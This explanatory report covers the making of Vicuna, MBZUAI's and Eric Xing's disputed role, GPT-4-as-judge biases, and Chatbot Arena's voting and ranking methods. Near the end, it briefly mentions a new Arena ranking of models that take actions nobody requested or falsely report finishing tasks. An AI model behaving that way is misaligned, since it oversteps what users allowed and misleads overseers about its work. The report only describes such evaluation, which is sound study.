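# MBZUAI, Eric Xing and the making of Vicuna and Chatbot Arena

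## Vicuna and the people who made it

Vicuna is an AI chatbot that researchers from five universities released on 30 March 2023, four months after OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public. They took a language model from Meta and trained it a little further on people's conversations with ChatGPT, spending about $300 on computing. The team called itself LMSYS, short for Large Model Systems. A few weeks later it launched Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. LMSYS became a non-profit corporation in September 2024.

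LMSYS traces its origin to UC Berkeley, Stanford, UC San Diego, Carnegie Mellon and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. Accounts of MBZUAI's role differ. *Vicuna, Altman, and the importance of green AI* (2023), an article on MBZUAI's own site, says the university's president, Eric Xing, "led a global collaboration" with the four American universities. Joseph Gonzalez, a Berkeley professor who also advised the project, gave a different account that August in an interview for SuperDataScience's *Vicuña, Gorilla, Chatbot Arena and Socially Beneficial LLMs* (2023). He described a few days' hacking by his own students over a break. He named collaborators at Stanford, UC San Diego and, with less certainty, Carnegie Mellon, but did not name MBZUAI among them.

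Some of this difference comes from how the team formed. Xing had ties to both Abu Dhabi and Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh, and most of the connections between MBZUAI and Berkeley came through people he had taught or employed in Pittsburgh.

### Pre-training, fine-tuning and open weights

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which start out random. In pre-training, the long and expensive stage, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and each batch of errors leads to small changes in the parameters. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples and mostly teaches the model how to behave. Meta released LLaMA, the model Vicuna was built on, in February 2023 with pre-training only. Gonzalez said it held plenty of knowledge but "doesn't really speak, doesn't chat".

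Fine-tuning took far less computing than pre-training. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), which announced the chatbot, put the pre-training of LLaMA's 13-billion-parameter version at 135,000 GPU-hours (GPUs are the kind of chip used to train such models). Fine-tuning Vicuna took eight GPUs for one day, or at most 192 GPU-hours, about a seven-hundredth as much.

LLaMA was an open-weights model, meaning that Meta gave researchers the finished parameters without the training data and code. Researchers could run or fine-tune the model, but could not repeat or inspect its original training. Vicuna could not have existed without that release, since no university group would have obtained the 135,000 GPU-hours needed for the original training over a spring break.

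### How the team knew one another

Xing is the first president of MBZUAI, in Abu Dhabi. His official biography, MBZUAI's *Professor Eric Xing*, lists his computer science professorship at Carnegie Mellon under his earlier career, along with his founding of Petuum, a company that makes software for running machine learning across many computers. However, the World Economic Forum's *Eric Xing* describes him as holding both university posts at once, and he signed research papers in 2022 with both affiliations. "Carnegie Mellon" and "MBZUAI" on the list of Vicuna's universities may therefore both refer to Xing.

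Qirong Ho followed a similar path. He earned his doctorate in machine learning at Carnegie Mellon, co-founded Petuum with Xing and became its chief technology officer. MBZUAI's *Inspiring the next generation of machine learning systems graduates* (2021) introduced him as a new assistant professor that December. Ho was not on the Vicuna team, though LMSYS thanked him for help with the computers that ran the public demo.

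Hao Zhang did the most to connect this circle with Berkeley. He started a PhD under Xing in 2014 and finished it in 2020, according to *How to train your Vicuna*, Imperial College London's notice for a talk he gave there. He writes on his UC San Diego page that he was on leave from 2016, working at Petuum as director of scalable machine learning. In 2021 he moved to Berkeley as a postdoctoral researcher with Ion Stoica. In October 2022 he gave a talk at MBZUAI, Xing's new university, at the first workshop of CASL, an open-source software project that Xing founded and whose technical committee includes Ho. He became an assistant professor at UC San Diego in 2023.

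Stoica directs Berkeley's Sky Computing Lab and, as RAISE Summit's *Ion Stoica* notes, co-founded the data companies Databricks and Anyscale. Gonzalez co-directs the lab. Most of the students on Vicuna were theirs. Lianmin Zheng, whom both men advised, was doing a doctorate on systems for training and serving large models. Wei-Lin Chiang, a student of Stoica's, worked on SkyPilot, a program that finds cheap computers across competing cloud services. Ying Sheng was a doctoral student at Stanford. Yonghao Zhuang had worked with the Berkeley group in 2021 as Zhang's undergraduate intern, while at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, before starting a PhD under Xing at Carnegie Mellon.

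These people had already worked together on two research papers. The earlier one, from January 2022, deals with models too big for the memory of a single chip. Engineers can split one operation, such as a large matrix multiplication, over several chips, which keeps every chip busy but requires them to exchange data constantly. Or they can divide the model into successive stages and give each stage to a different group of chips. This requires far less data exchange, but some chips sit idle waiting for work. Very large models need both methods, and finding a good combination by hand took experts a great deal of tuning, which they had to redo for each new model or cluster.

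Zheng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Alpa*, automated the job. Their software takes a description of the model and the cluster and divides both into stages. It tries to keep the kind of splitting that needs more communication among chips with fast connections, and to put the boundaries between stages where connections are slow. It uses an integer linear programme to find the fastest way to divide the individual operations in each candidate stage, then uses the resulting times to choose the stage boundaries by dynamic programming. On GPT models, Alpa ran about as fast as Megatron-LM, a system that specialists had built for that architecture. On a "mixture of experts", a model that sends each piece of text through only some of its parts, it ran 3.5 times as fast as the hand-tuned DeepSpeed on two machines and 9.7 times as fast on four.

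Alpa left an awkward step at each boundary between stages, where one group of chips has to send its results to another group that may need them divided differently. *On Optimizing the Communication of Model Parallelism* (Zhuang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) addresses this transfer. Suppose one chip must send a block of data to *A* machines with *B* chips each, and sending the block once between machines takes time *t*.

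- If the sender serves every chip separately, delivery takes *ABt*.
- If it sends one copy to each machine and the chips inside share it over their fast local links, delivery takes *At*.
- If it cuts the block into *AB* pieces, gives one to each chip and has all of them swap, delivery takes 2*t*, however many machines there are.

In their own broadcast method, each receiver starts passing data on while it is still receiving, so the two halves of the 2*t* overlap. With a schedule that also runs communication during computation, the system moved data up to ten times as fast as earlier ones in small tests. The gains in full training runs were smaller, at 10% for a GPT model and 50% for an image model called U-Transformer.

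The affiliations on this second paper show how these people were connected. By then Zhuang was at Carnegie Mellon, Ho was at MBZUAI and Petuum, and Xing was at all three. Hexu Zhao of Tsinghua University did part of the work as an intern at MBZUAI, and Zhang lists Zhao among his interns for the same year. MBZUAI later presented the paper as "building on the success of Vicuna", but it went online in November 2022, four months before Vicuna existed. The MLSys conference did not publish it until 2023.

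Seven of Vicuna's twelve team members had co-written both papers: Zheng, Zhang, Yonghao Zhuang, Zhuohan Li, Gonzalez, Stoica and Xing. Xing had therefore been publishing with the Berkeley group for over a year when Vicuna appeared, so his presence on the project is unsurprising. This history is weak evidence of what he did there, because a supervisor named on three joint works may have contributed very different amounts to each.

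The earlier research did not supply Vicuna's training software either. LMSYS reports using FSDP, a standard PyTorch feature that spreads a model over several GPUs, and training on eight GPUs in one place hardly requires Alpa. The research was more useful later, when the team had to run many chatbots at once. In his Imperial talk, Zhang named AlpaServe, a system for sharing GPUs among several models, as one of two techniques that made this possible.

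### Eight GPUs for a day

The immediate precedent for Vicuna was Alpaca, a chatbot that a Stanford group had made by fine-tuning LLaMA on 52,000 examples generated with one of OpenAI's models. Carlos Guestrin, Gonzalez's former adviser, led the Stanford project. Gonzalez's students thought they could beat Alpaca with better data from ShareGPT, a website and browser extension for publishing ChatGPT conversations. Users posted the exchanges they found funny or impressive, so in Gonzalez's view they had already filtered the data.

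The team downloaded about 70,000 conversations, some 800 megabytes, through the site's public interface. They converted the web formatting back into plain marked-up text, removed some inappropriate or low-quality material, and split long conversations into segments short enough for the model to read. Gonzalez thought this cleanup mattered. Koala, a chatbot that another Berkeley group was making at the same time, later ranked below Vicuna, and his best guess was that this was because its makers had left the web formatting in.

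For the training itself the team started from Stanford's published scripts and made three changes, which LMSYS describes in the announcement.

They first adapted the scripts to conversations with many turns. During training, the model processes the whole conversation, including the user's messages, but the loss (the measure of error used to adjust the model) is calculated only on the chatbot's words. The model so learns to answer people rather than imitate their questions.

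They also raised the context length, the amount of text the model can take in at once, from 512 tokens to 2,048. A token is a word or a piece of one. Memory was the obstacle, because in the standard method a model compares every token with every other, so four times the length means sixteen times as many comparisons. The team used two known techniques to reduce memory use. Gradient checkpointing discards intermediate results and recomputes them when needed, which takes more time but saves memory. Flash attention makes the comparisons block by block, without storing the full table.

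The third change was to train on idle cloud machines, which cloud companies rent out at a steep discount on condition that they can take them back at any moment. SkyPilot, the Berkeley program, rents these machines, restarts the job after an interruption and moves it to another zone if necessary. This cut the cost of training the 13-billion-parameter model from around $1,000 to $300, and that of a smaller, 7-billion-parameter one from $500 to about $140. LMSYS says it needed the savings because its dataset was "40x larger" than Alpaca's. That figure presumably refers to the amount of text, since Vicuna had only 70,000 examples to Alpaca's 52,000, but each ShareGPT example could be a long conversation.

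The $300 training cost became the second most quoted fact about Vicuna, after the claim that it had "90%" of ChatGPT's quality. MBZUAI's *Collaboration releases Vicuna* (2023), a press release from 11 April, compared it with more than $4 million for training ChatGPT. The comparison is not like-for-like, because the $300 leaves out the pre-training, which Meta had paid for, and the data, which ChatGPT had generated. Alpaca is a fairer comparison, since Stanford spent $500 on generating its examples and $100 on training. The Decoder's *Vicuna* pointed out at the time that the newer chatbot was cheaper than Alpaca because its data cost nothing.

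Accounts differ on how long this took. Gonzalez spoke of a few days. Chiang called it a "weekend project" when talking to Quinn for *In The Arena*, a profile for the investment firm Felicis, yet the same article describes the students creating Vicuna over about four months. Four months cannot be right for the model itself, because LLaMA had been out for only about five weeks and the Stanford scripts for less. It may be right for the students' whole turn towards chatbots after ChatGPT appeared. Either way, this was a small, fast job by people who already had the tools, and it left little time for anybody to direct it from a distance.

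### What the team released

The team published its code for training, serving and evaluating chatbots as FastChat, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and put up a free online demo. It also released Vicuna's weights, though at first only indirectly. LMSYS's *Vicuna Model Card* warns that the file is a "delta", the difference between Vicuna's parameters and LLaMA's. Users had to get LLaMA from Meta and add the two together, so LMSYS was not distributing Meta's model.

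The team did not release the conversations used to train Vicuna. "There is no plan to release the dataset", it wrote, without giving a reason. Part of the reason may have been that the people who shared their chats on ShareGPT had not agreed to their use as training data. Outsiders could study the training method and use the model, but they could not repeat the training exactly or check what data had gone into it. Xing and colleagues tried to close this kind of gap with LLM360 at the end of the year.

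LMSYS called Vicuna "open-source", which was accurate for the code but overstated for the demo and weights. The demo was for non-commercial use only, subject to Meta's licence for LLaMA, OpenAI's terms for text that its models generate, and ShareGPT's privacy practices. The model card also listed a non-commercial licence for the weights. According to FastChat's version history, the team replaced the deltas with complete weights in June 2023, in a version trained on twice as many ShareGPT conversations, and moved Vicuna to Meta's newer Llama 2 on 1 August. The Llama 2 version carries the Llama 2 Community License, which loosened the terms to allow most commercial use.

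Demand was high from the start, though not quite as high as people later remembered. *Building the Future*, an article by Balkansky and Reeder for the investment firm Sequoia, reports millions of visitors within two weeks. Chiang's CV from some months after the launch lists just over three million requests to the demo in total, and a visitor usually makes more than one request. It also lists three million downloads of the models.

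## What the credits and the official accounts say about MBZUAI's part

MBZUAI donated some of the machines that handled the three million requests. The evidence is in the credits in LMSYS's work, beginning with the Vicuna announcement. On 3 May 2023, *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) presented the site where visitors vote on anonymous chatbots. In June, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested how well one language model can grade the answers of others. In September, *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) released a million conversations from the Vicuna demo and the voting site. The next year, another paper titled *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) set out the voting site's statistical methods.

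| Document | Is Xing an author? | Credit to MBZUAI or its staff |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna announcement, March 2023 | Yes, as one of three advisors in alphabetical order | One of five partner universities; thanks to Qirong Ho for "support on the serving cluster" |
| Zheng and colleagues, Arena launch post, May 2023 | No | Thanks for "donating compute resources" |
| Zheng and colleagues, model-judge paper, June 2023 | Yes | One of 11 donors; thanks to Ho for discussions |
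| Zheng and colleagues, conversation dataset, September 2023 | Yes | One of 11 donors, and one of six sponsors of Chatbot Arena |
| Chiang and colleagues, Arena paper, 2024 | No | One of six sponsors |
| LMSYS, page about itself | No authors listed | One of five universities where LMSYS began, and one of 19 donors |

Xing's name appears only where the whole Vicuna team is credited. All twelve members are listed on the two 2023 papers, the model-judge paper and the dataset paper, each with one additional author. Only six of the twelve wrote the Arena launch post, and the same six are among the 2024 paper's eleven authors. The other six, including Xing, are on neither. Xing was therefore not singled out for omission, but his name on the two 2023 papers may reflect little more than membership of the original team. The launch post thanks "other members of the Vicuna team" for feedback, which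 includes Xing but doesn't specify what he contributed.

Both 2023 papers list Xing under Carnegie Mellon and MBZUAI, and no other author has an MBZUAI affiliation.

The order of names on the dataset paper is a small sign that Zhang, by then a professor, had replaced Xing as the third supervisor. Computer scientists usually list supervisors last. The Vicuna announcement had named Gonzalez, Stoica and Xing as advisors and listed Zhang with the students. The dataset paper ends with Gonzalez, Stoica and Zhang, and a footnote says that these three are in alphabetical order. Xing comes just before them.

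The donor lists are harder to interpret because they give no amounts. The two 2023 papers list MBZUAI and the same ten companies, including Google, Microsoft and Uber, as donors. The identical lists suggest a standing group of backers rather than gifts towards either paper. LMSYS accepts donations of cash, GPUs and cloud credits, but its page does not specify which of these MBZUAI gave. Only the Arena launch post specifies the type of donation, which it lists as computing.

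### What the donated machines did

Running Vicuna for the public took far more computing than training it, which took one day on eight Nvidia A100 data-centre GPUs. The demo and the voting site were free, required no registration and had to keep many chatbots available for months.

LMSYS built its serving software around a central controller and "workers", GPU machines that each hold a copy of a model. The workers can sit in an institution's own cluster or in a commercial cloud, so LMSYS could connect donated machines anywhere. The thanks to Ho show that somebody at MBZUAI was already helping with this system in March, almost a month before the voting site opened.

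The number of people each GPU could serve depended mainly on its memory. A chatbot writes one token at a time, and it stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for each new one. For a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model, these results can take up 1.7 gigabytes per conversation. The model needs about 26 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter, so the remaining memory on a 40-gigabyte A100 has room for about eight long conversations at once. The software of the time fit fewer because it wasted 60% to 80% of that space by reserving memory for text that often never came and leaving unusable gaps between conversations.

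*vLLM*, by Kwon, Li and colleagues, describes the Berkeley group's fix. Their program splits the stored results into small blocks, puts them wherever memory is free, and adds a block only when the conversation needs one. Waste fell below 4%, so each GPU could handle many more conversations at once. LMSYS adopted the program for its most popular models in mid-April and halved the number of GPUs it needed for that traffic, which averaged 30,000 requests a day and peaked at 60,000. Xing neither co-wrote the post nor is credited in it. MBZUAI helped with the machines, but the software that let LMSYS handle this traffic with so few of them came from Berkeley.

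According to Kwon and colleagues, LMSYS did all this with "a limited number of university-sponsored GPUs". They do not name the university. MBZUAI is the obvious candidate, since the Arena launch post had thanked it for computing only weeks before, and it is the only university on any of the donor lists. But the phrase could also cover machines belonging to Berkeley or another partner. MBZUAI very probably supplied some of these GPUs, but it is not known how many, or whether they were in Abu Dhabi.

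The service's total computing use is also hard to determine. In the dataset paper, Zheng and colleagues report hosting 25 models on "dozens of A100 GPUs" between April and August 2023 and using several thousand A100-hours. Those figures are hard to reconcile, because five months contain about 3,600 hours, so two dozen A100s running throughout would have used about 86,000 GPU-hours. The reported total may cover only the million conversations in the dataset, which the team selected from a larger collection, or most of the GPUs may have run only part of the time.

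LMSYS paid $300 for 192 GPU-hours to train Vicuna, or about $1.56 an hour. At that rate, serving the public for five months would have cost between several thousand dollars and about $135,000, which gives a rough idea of what the donated machines were worth. Even the low end is more than ten times the cost of training Vicuna. Leaving aside the cost of LLaMA, which Meta had paid, the donated machines went towards the more expensive part of the project.

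MBZUAI's help probably mattered most at the beginning. It was the only institution thanked for resources in the launch post. By September, Chatbot Arena had five other sponsors, including the investment firm a16z and Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data-science competitions. Balkansky and Reeder report that by 2024 free credits were paying for the site's hosting and its use of commercial models.

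### How MBZUAI described its role

MBZUAI's first statement, the press release of 11 April 2023, called Vicuna the work of "a global collaboration" among the five universities and named no leader. The article of 22 June said that Xing "led" that collaboration. On 14 August, MBZUAI's *Llama 2* (2023) used nearly the same sentence but said that he "was part of" the collaboration. Aletihad's *New high-quality chatbot at low cost of $300* (2023) carried an interview that Xing gave in October to WAM, the Emirati state news agency. In it, he attributed Vicuna to the five universities and did not claim to have led them.

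The claim of leadership therefore appears in one of four statements, and MBZUAI soon returned to a weaker claim. LMSYS's credits do not support it either. They name Zheng and Zhang as the contacts for Vicuna and list the three advisors alphabetically, without ranking them. MBZUAI may have meant that Xing led the university's side of the work, which would be easier to believe, but most readers would not take the sentence that way.

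In the June article, MBZUAI also presents Vicuna as an attempt to deal with the financial and environmental costs of large language models. LMSYS gave a different reason in its original announcement, writing that OpenAI's secrecy about how ChatGPT worked was holding back research, and did not mention carbon emissions. In the interview that Balkansky and Reeder published, Chiang recalled that Vicuna started as "just a fun project". The environmental argument seems to have been MBZUAI's addition.

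That argument relied on comparing Vicuna's $300 with more than $4 million, a ratio of about 13,000 to one. In October Xing attributed the larger sum to GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 and later developed into the models behind ChatGPT. That sum is a pre-training cost, so a fair comparison has to include the cost of pre-training LLaMA.

At LMSYS's discounted price of $1.56 an hour, LLaMA's 135,000 GPU-hours would cost about $210,000. LMSYS expected Vicuna's $300 training job to cost around $1,000 without the discount, or $5.20 an hour, and at that price LLaMA's training would cost about $700,000. Vicuna's own training adds very little to either total. By this rough correction, GPT-3 cost about six to nineteen times as much to train as Vicuna. That is still a real saving, but most of the credit belongs to Meta, which had trained a much smaller model. MBZUAI and Xing cited about 500 tonnes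 of carbon for OpenAI's model but gave no figure for Vicuna, saying only that its footprint was much smaller.

MBZUAI's claim that Vicuna was cheap to run was better supported. A 13-billion-parameter model fits on one GPU, while MBZUAI estimated that ChatGPT needed dozens. It acknowledged that OpenAI had never published ChatGPT's size, so the exact saving was a guess. A single GPU could also serve only a handful of people at once, so LMSYS needed many GPUs.

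Xing's figures for Vicuna's popularity need more caution. He told WAM that it had gained a quarter of a million users in its first two weeks and had more than three million by October. The conversations in the LMSYS dataset, which run to August, came from about 210,000 internet addresses. Addresses don't correspond exactly to people, and the dataset is only a selection, but three million users would still be a big jump. Chiang and colleagues, using Google Analytics, estimated that just over a million people had visited the site by March 2024, five months after the interview. Chiang's CV lists about three million requests to the demo and three million downloads of the models, and Xing's three million was probably one of these. His figure for the first two weeks is more plausible than the "millions of visitors" in Balkansky and Reeder's account of the same period.

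He made two other slips in the interview. He said that Vicuna had received "around 90% positive feedback", but that figure came from a comparison in which OpenAI's GPT-4 graded the answers. He also described Vicuna as available only for research, two months after the team had released a version that allowed most commercial use. Slips like these are common in interviews, but they make this one a poor source for details of the project.

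### Accounts that leave MBZUAI out

The Decoder's report on Vicuna's launch named Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and UC San Diego but not MBZUAI, possibly because the first version of LMSYS's announcement did not mention it either. The current version does, but LMSYS has edited the page since March 2023, at least to add links to the model-judge paper.

Other early reports conflict. A Tistory blog post from 5 April 2023 includes a preview of the Vicuna page with the same four universities in the byline. But 51CTO's *单个GPU就能跑!UC伯克利领头,130亿参数「小羊驼」权重公布*, a Chinese report from the day the team released Vicuna's weights, names MBZUAI as the fifth partner. Both could be accurate if the original page had a short byline at the top and a full list of partners at the bottom, as the current page does. The Decoder's reporter might then have copied the byline. Only a saved copy of the page from 30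 March could settle this. MBZUAI was publicly claiming to be one of the five partners by 11 April, and LMSYS has since confirmed it.

Sequoia's 2024 history of the project mentions neither Xing nor MBZUAI. Balkansky and Reeder describe Vicuna as the work of researchers in Berkeley's Sky Computing Lab, advised by Stoica and Gonzalez. They were writing about fellowships that Sequoia had awarded to members of that lab, and they simplified the story accordingly. They count Ying Sheng, a Stanford doctoral student, among the lab's researchers. They also leave out the parts that Stanford and UC San Diego played in Vicuna, so their omission of MBZUAI is weak evidence that it did little.

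Their account is better evidence of who started the project. Like Gonzalez in his 2023 interview, Chiang describes young researchers trying something out and being surprised at how well it worked. Both men were at Berkeley and may have seen mostly Berkeley's side of it. Yet MBZUAI's statements are less specific, and they do not identify a decision, a method or a piece of code that Xing or Ho contributed to Vicuna. Xing may still have shaped the work in conversation, as advisors often do, and neither an author list nor a note of thanks for GPUs would record that.

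## How doubts about Vicuna led to public voting

LMSYS claimed that Vicuna had "90%" of ChatGPT's quality, with a footnote describing the test as "fun and non-scientific". The number was repeated much more widely than the footnote. Over the next three months, the team opened a public voting site and checked its original method against human judges.

### GPT-4's marks out of ten

Open-ended questions have no single right answer that a program can check, so the team's first solution was to have GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month, mark the answers. GPT-4 also generated the questions, in eight categories including roleplay, coding and mathematics, and rough estimation puzzles. The team kept ten questions per category and collected answers from Vicuna, LLaMA, Alpaca, ChatGPT and Google's Bard.

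GPT-4 then compared Vicuna with each of the other four. For every question it received both answers in one prompt and gave each a mark out of 10, considering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. With 80 questions, the highest possible total was 800. LMSYS published these totals:

| Opponent | Opponent's total | Vicuna's total | Vicuna's total as a share of the opponent's |
|---|---|---|---|
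| LLaMA | 513 | 694 | 135% |
| Alpaca | 583 | 704 | 121% |
| Bard | 664 | 655.5 | 99% |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 | 92% |

The "90%" comes from the last row, where Vicuna's 638 marks are 92% of ChatGPT's 693. This is a ratio of total marks, not a win rate. GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer as equal to or better than ChatGPT's on only 45% of the questions. It also gave weak models generous marks. LLaMA, which had no training in conversation, got 64% of the maximum, so Vicuna could get 92% of ChatGPT's marks and still be much less capable.

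A bigger problem is that Vicuna's total ranged from 638 to 704 depending on its opponent, although the questions were the same. That 66-point range is larger than the 55 points separating Vicuna from ChatGPT, and Vicuna scored higher against Alpaca than ChatGPT did against Vicuna. GPT-4 evidently marked each answer relative to the one beside it, so the totals don't measure quality on a fixed scale.

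LMSYS acknowledged some of the weaknesses, warning that GPT-4 was not very good at judging code and mathematics, that language models make things up, and that the method was not yet rigorous.

Chiang said that people had doubted whether Vicuna was really better. "As researchers, we wanted a scientific way to convince them", he told Balkansky and Reeder, and he presented Chatbot Arena as the result. He was speaking to his funders more than a year afterwards. In the launch post, Zheng and colleagues gave a more technical reason, writing that GPT-4's marking offered no good way to rank many models or to add new ones cheaply. Both reasons are plausible, and they don't conflict.

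The most thorough test of the doubts was *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, in which Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) asked whether training a weaker model on ChatGPT's answers really closes the gap between the two. They fine-tuned their own models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, rather than testing Vicuna itself. Their training data was a similar mixture that included about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations. The paper came out in May 2023, a month after the voting site opened, so it cannot have prompted the site. But LMSYS had thanked three of the paper's authors for discussions when it announced Vicuna, and may have heard their objections early.

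They then showed 71 crowd workers pairs of answers to 255 prompts, one from ChatGPT and one from an imitation model, without saying which was which. The workers rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The researchers had left out coding prompts because crowd workers couldn't review those reliably.

A test of factual knowledge gave the opposite result. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with answers in Wikipedia, ChatGPT scored 31. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20 before the imitation training and 15 after it, and the 7-billion-parameter version fell from 17 to 10. The models had learned ChatGPT's style. Before the training, LLaMA used a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT used one. After training on the largest dataset, it did so in 81%, and the share of its answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Crowd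 workers without specialist knowledge could easily miss the errors in these answers, and GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as theirs.

### Checking the judge against people

In June, the model-judge paper tested GPT-4's verdicts against those of human experts. Zheng and colleagues wrote a new set of 80 questions, called MT-Bench, by hand, again with ten in each of eight categories. Every question has a follow-up. For example, one asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs and cast about 3,000 votes.

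GPT-4 agreed with the human raters 85% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. These figures leave out ties, so guessing would give 50%. With ties included, agreement was 66% between GPT-4 and a human and 63% between two humans, against 33% for guessing. By both measures, GPT-4 predicted a person's choice about as well as another person could. Its agreement with humans was close to 100% when one model was much stronger, but only about 70% when the two were closely matched, which is when good judging matters most for a ranking.

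The paper also tested several ways in which a model judge can go wrong:

- **Order.** The team generated two similar answers to each question and showed them to the judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict 65% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude-v1 only 24%. Both tended to prefer whichever answer came first.
- **Length.** The team padded 23 answers by rewording the list in each one and adding the reworded copy, with no new information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 in 9%.
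- **Self-preference.** GPT-4's answers had a 10% higher win rate when GPT-4 was the judge than when people were. For Claude-v1 the difference was 25%. The team had too little data to say whether this was a real bias.
- **Mathematics.** GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, including on an elementary problem that it could solve by itself. When the team had it solve the problem first and then showed it that solution while it marked, the failures fell to three.

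A simple remedy for the order problem is to ask twice with the answers swapped and count a win only if both verdicts agree. The Vicuna announcement doesn't mention doing this, so the order of the answers may have affected the score of 638.

### Two anonymous chatbots and a vote

Chatbot Arena opened on 24 April, using computers that MBZUAI donated. Visitors can keep talking with both chatbots before they vote, and the site reveals the chatbots' names only afterwards. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of how voters' standards have risen, lists the four choices: A is better, B is better, a tie, or both are bad.

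To turn votes into a ranking, the team borrowed the Elo system from chess. If model A has rating R_A and model B has rating R_B, then A's expected score is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A win counts as 1, a tie as a half and a loss as 0. After each vote, A's rating changes according to how far its actual score, S_A, differs from the expected one:

new R_A = R_A + K × (S_A − E_A)

K is a constant that sets how much a single result can move a rating.

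In the first published ranking, Vicuna had 1169 points and Koala, the other Berkeley chatbot, came second with 1082. The 87-point difference gives Vicuna an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−87/400)), or about 0.62, so it should beat Koala about 62% of the time, leaving ties aside. If K is 4, Vicuna would gain 1.5 points for another win over Koala but lose 2.5 for a loss, because losing to a lower-rated opponent is more surprising.

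By the same formula, Vicuna's 161-point lead over Alpaca implies an expected score of 72%, and its 237-point lead over LLaMA implies 80%. GPT-4 had rated Vicuna above both on more than 90% of the questions it marked. The comparison is rough because the questions were different, but people's votes seem to have given Vicuna a smaller advantage than GPT-4's marks did.

The first ranking covered 24 April to 1 May 2023 and used 4,700 votes on nine models. That averaged about 130 votes for each of the 36 pairs, though the votes were unevenly spread. At first the team used its own guess at the ranking to favour pairs it expected to be strong match-ups. It later switched to random pairing, and it added one model near the end. Most prompts were in English, which may have held back ChatGLM, a bilingual model from Tsinghua University that came fifth. All nine models were open, and without ChatGPT among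 them the ranking could not test the "90%" claim. The team added OpenAI's models soon afterwards.

LMSYS's own chatbot had therefore come first on its site. The team offered some protection against favouritism by hiding the chatbots' names, ignoring votes from people who could already see them, and publishing the votes and code so that anybody could recalculate the ratings. These measures make it unlikely that the team miscounted in Vicuna's favour, but they offer less protection against voters who favoured it. Many early visitors had probably used the Vicuna demo and might have recognised its style. The team also withheld the conversations, citing privacy and toxic content, so outsiders couldn't check whether voters had asked the chatbots to identify themselves. By 2024 the site was filtering out conversations that mentioned a model or company by name.

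### From Elo to Bradley-Terry

Elo updates after each game and gives recent results more weight, which suits chess players because their strength changes over the years. A fixed version of a chatbot doesn't get better or worse, but Elo can give it a different rating if the same votes arrive in a different order.

In the 2024 Arena paper, Chiang and colleagues replaced Elo with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, because it gives better estimates. It assigns each chatbot a strength, ξ, and assumes that chatbot *m* beats chatbot *n* with probability 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_n − ξ_m)). This is Elo's curve on a different scale, so Vicuna's 87-point lead over Koala becomes a difference of 0.5. Unlike Elo, Bradley-Terry finds the strengths that best fit all the votes at once, so the order of the votes doesn't matter. It also provides margins of error. To correct for uneven pairing, the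 team gave more weight to votes on pairs that the site had shown less often.

By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, and 77% of the conversations were in English. To check vote quality, the team had Berkeley graduate students rejudge 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and weaker models, using search engines to check facts. The students agreed with the public 73% to 83% of the time and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the difference to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. Voters preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-13B in 81% of cases, while the two students preferred it in 87% and 89%. The public chose the right winner overall but underestimated its lead, as one would expect if voters sometimes miss errors in fluent answers.

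### The company and the leaderboard dispute

Hao Zhang told Lambert (2024), in *ChatBotArena*, that the site had nearly failed from lack of support a few months after launch. In 2024 its policy was to accept only unconditional gifts. It became a company, LMArena, in April 2025 and shortened its name to Arena in January 2026. In October 2026 it raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

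Arena earns its income from a paid evaluation service, which had reached $100 million a year by June, Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. It now sells services to AI developers whose products it ranks. It has also moved beyond preference votes. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) describes a new ranking of how often models take actions nobody requested, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely report that they have finished a task.

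The most serious challenge to the voting itself came in April 2025, with *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed two million battles and found that a few large companies had privately tested many versions of a model and published the score of only one. Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Every score contains some random error, so the highest of 27 scores is likely to be partly due to luck, even if all the versions are equally good.

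They also found that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weights models together received 30%. Such data can help a company train its models to rank higher on the site. In one experiment, adding the data to a model's training raised the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of questions taken from the site. Most of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, a company whose models Arena ranks, and the paper discloses this.

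Arena replied that its rules on private testing had been public since March 2024 and applied to everyone. It estimated the benefit of private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this shrank as new votes came in. It also objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and a model judge, so the training experiment did not show what would happen with live voters.

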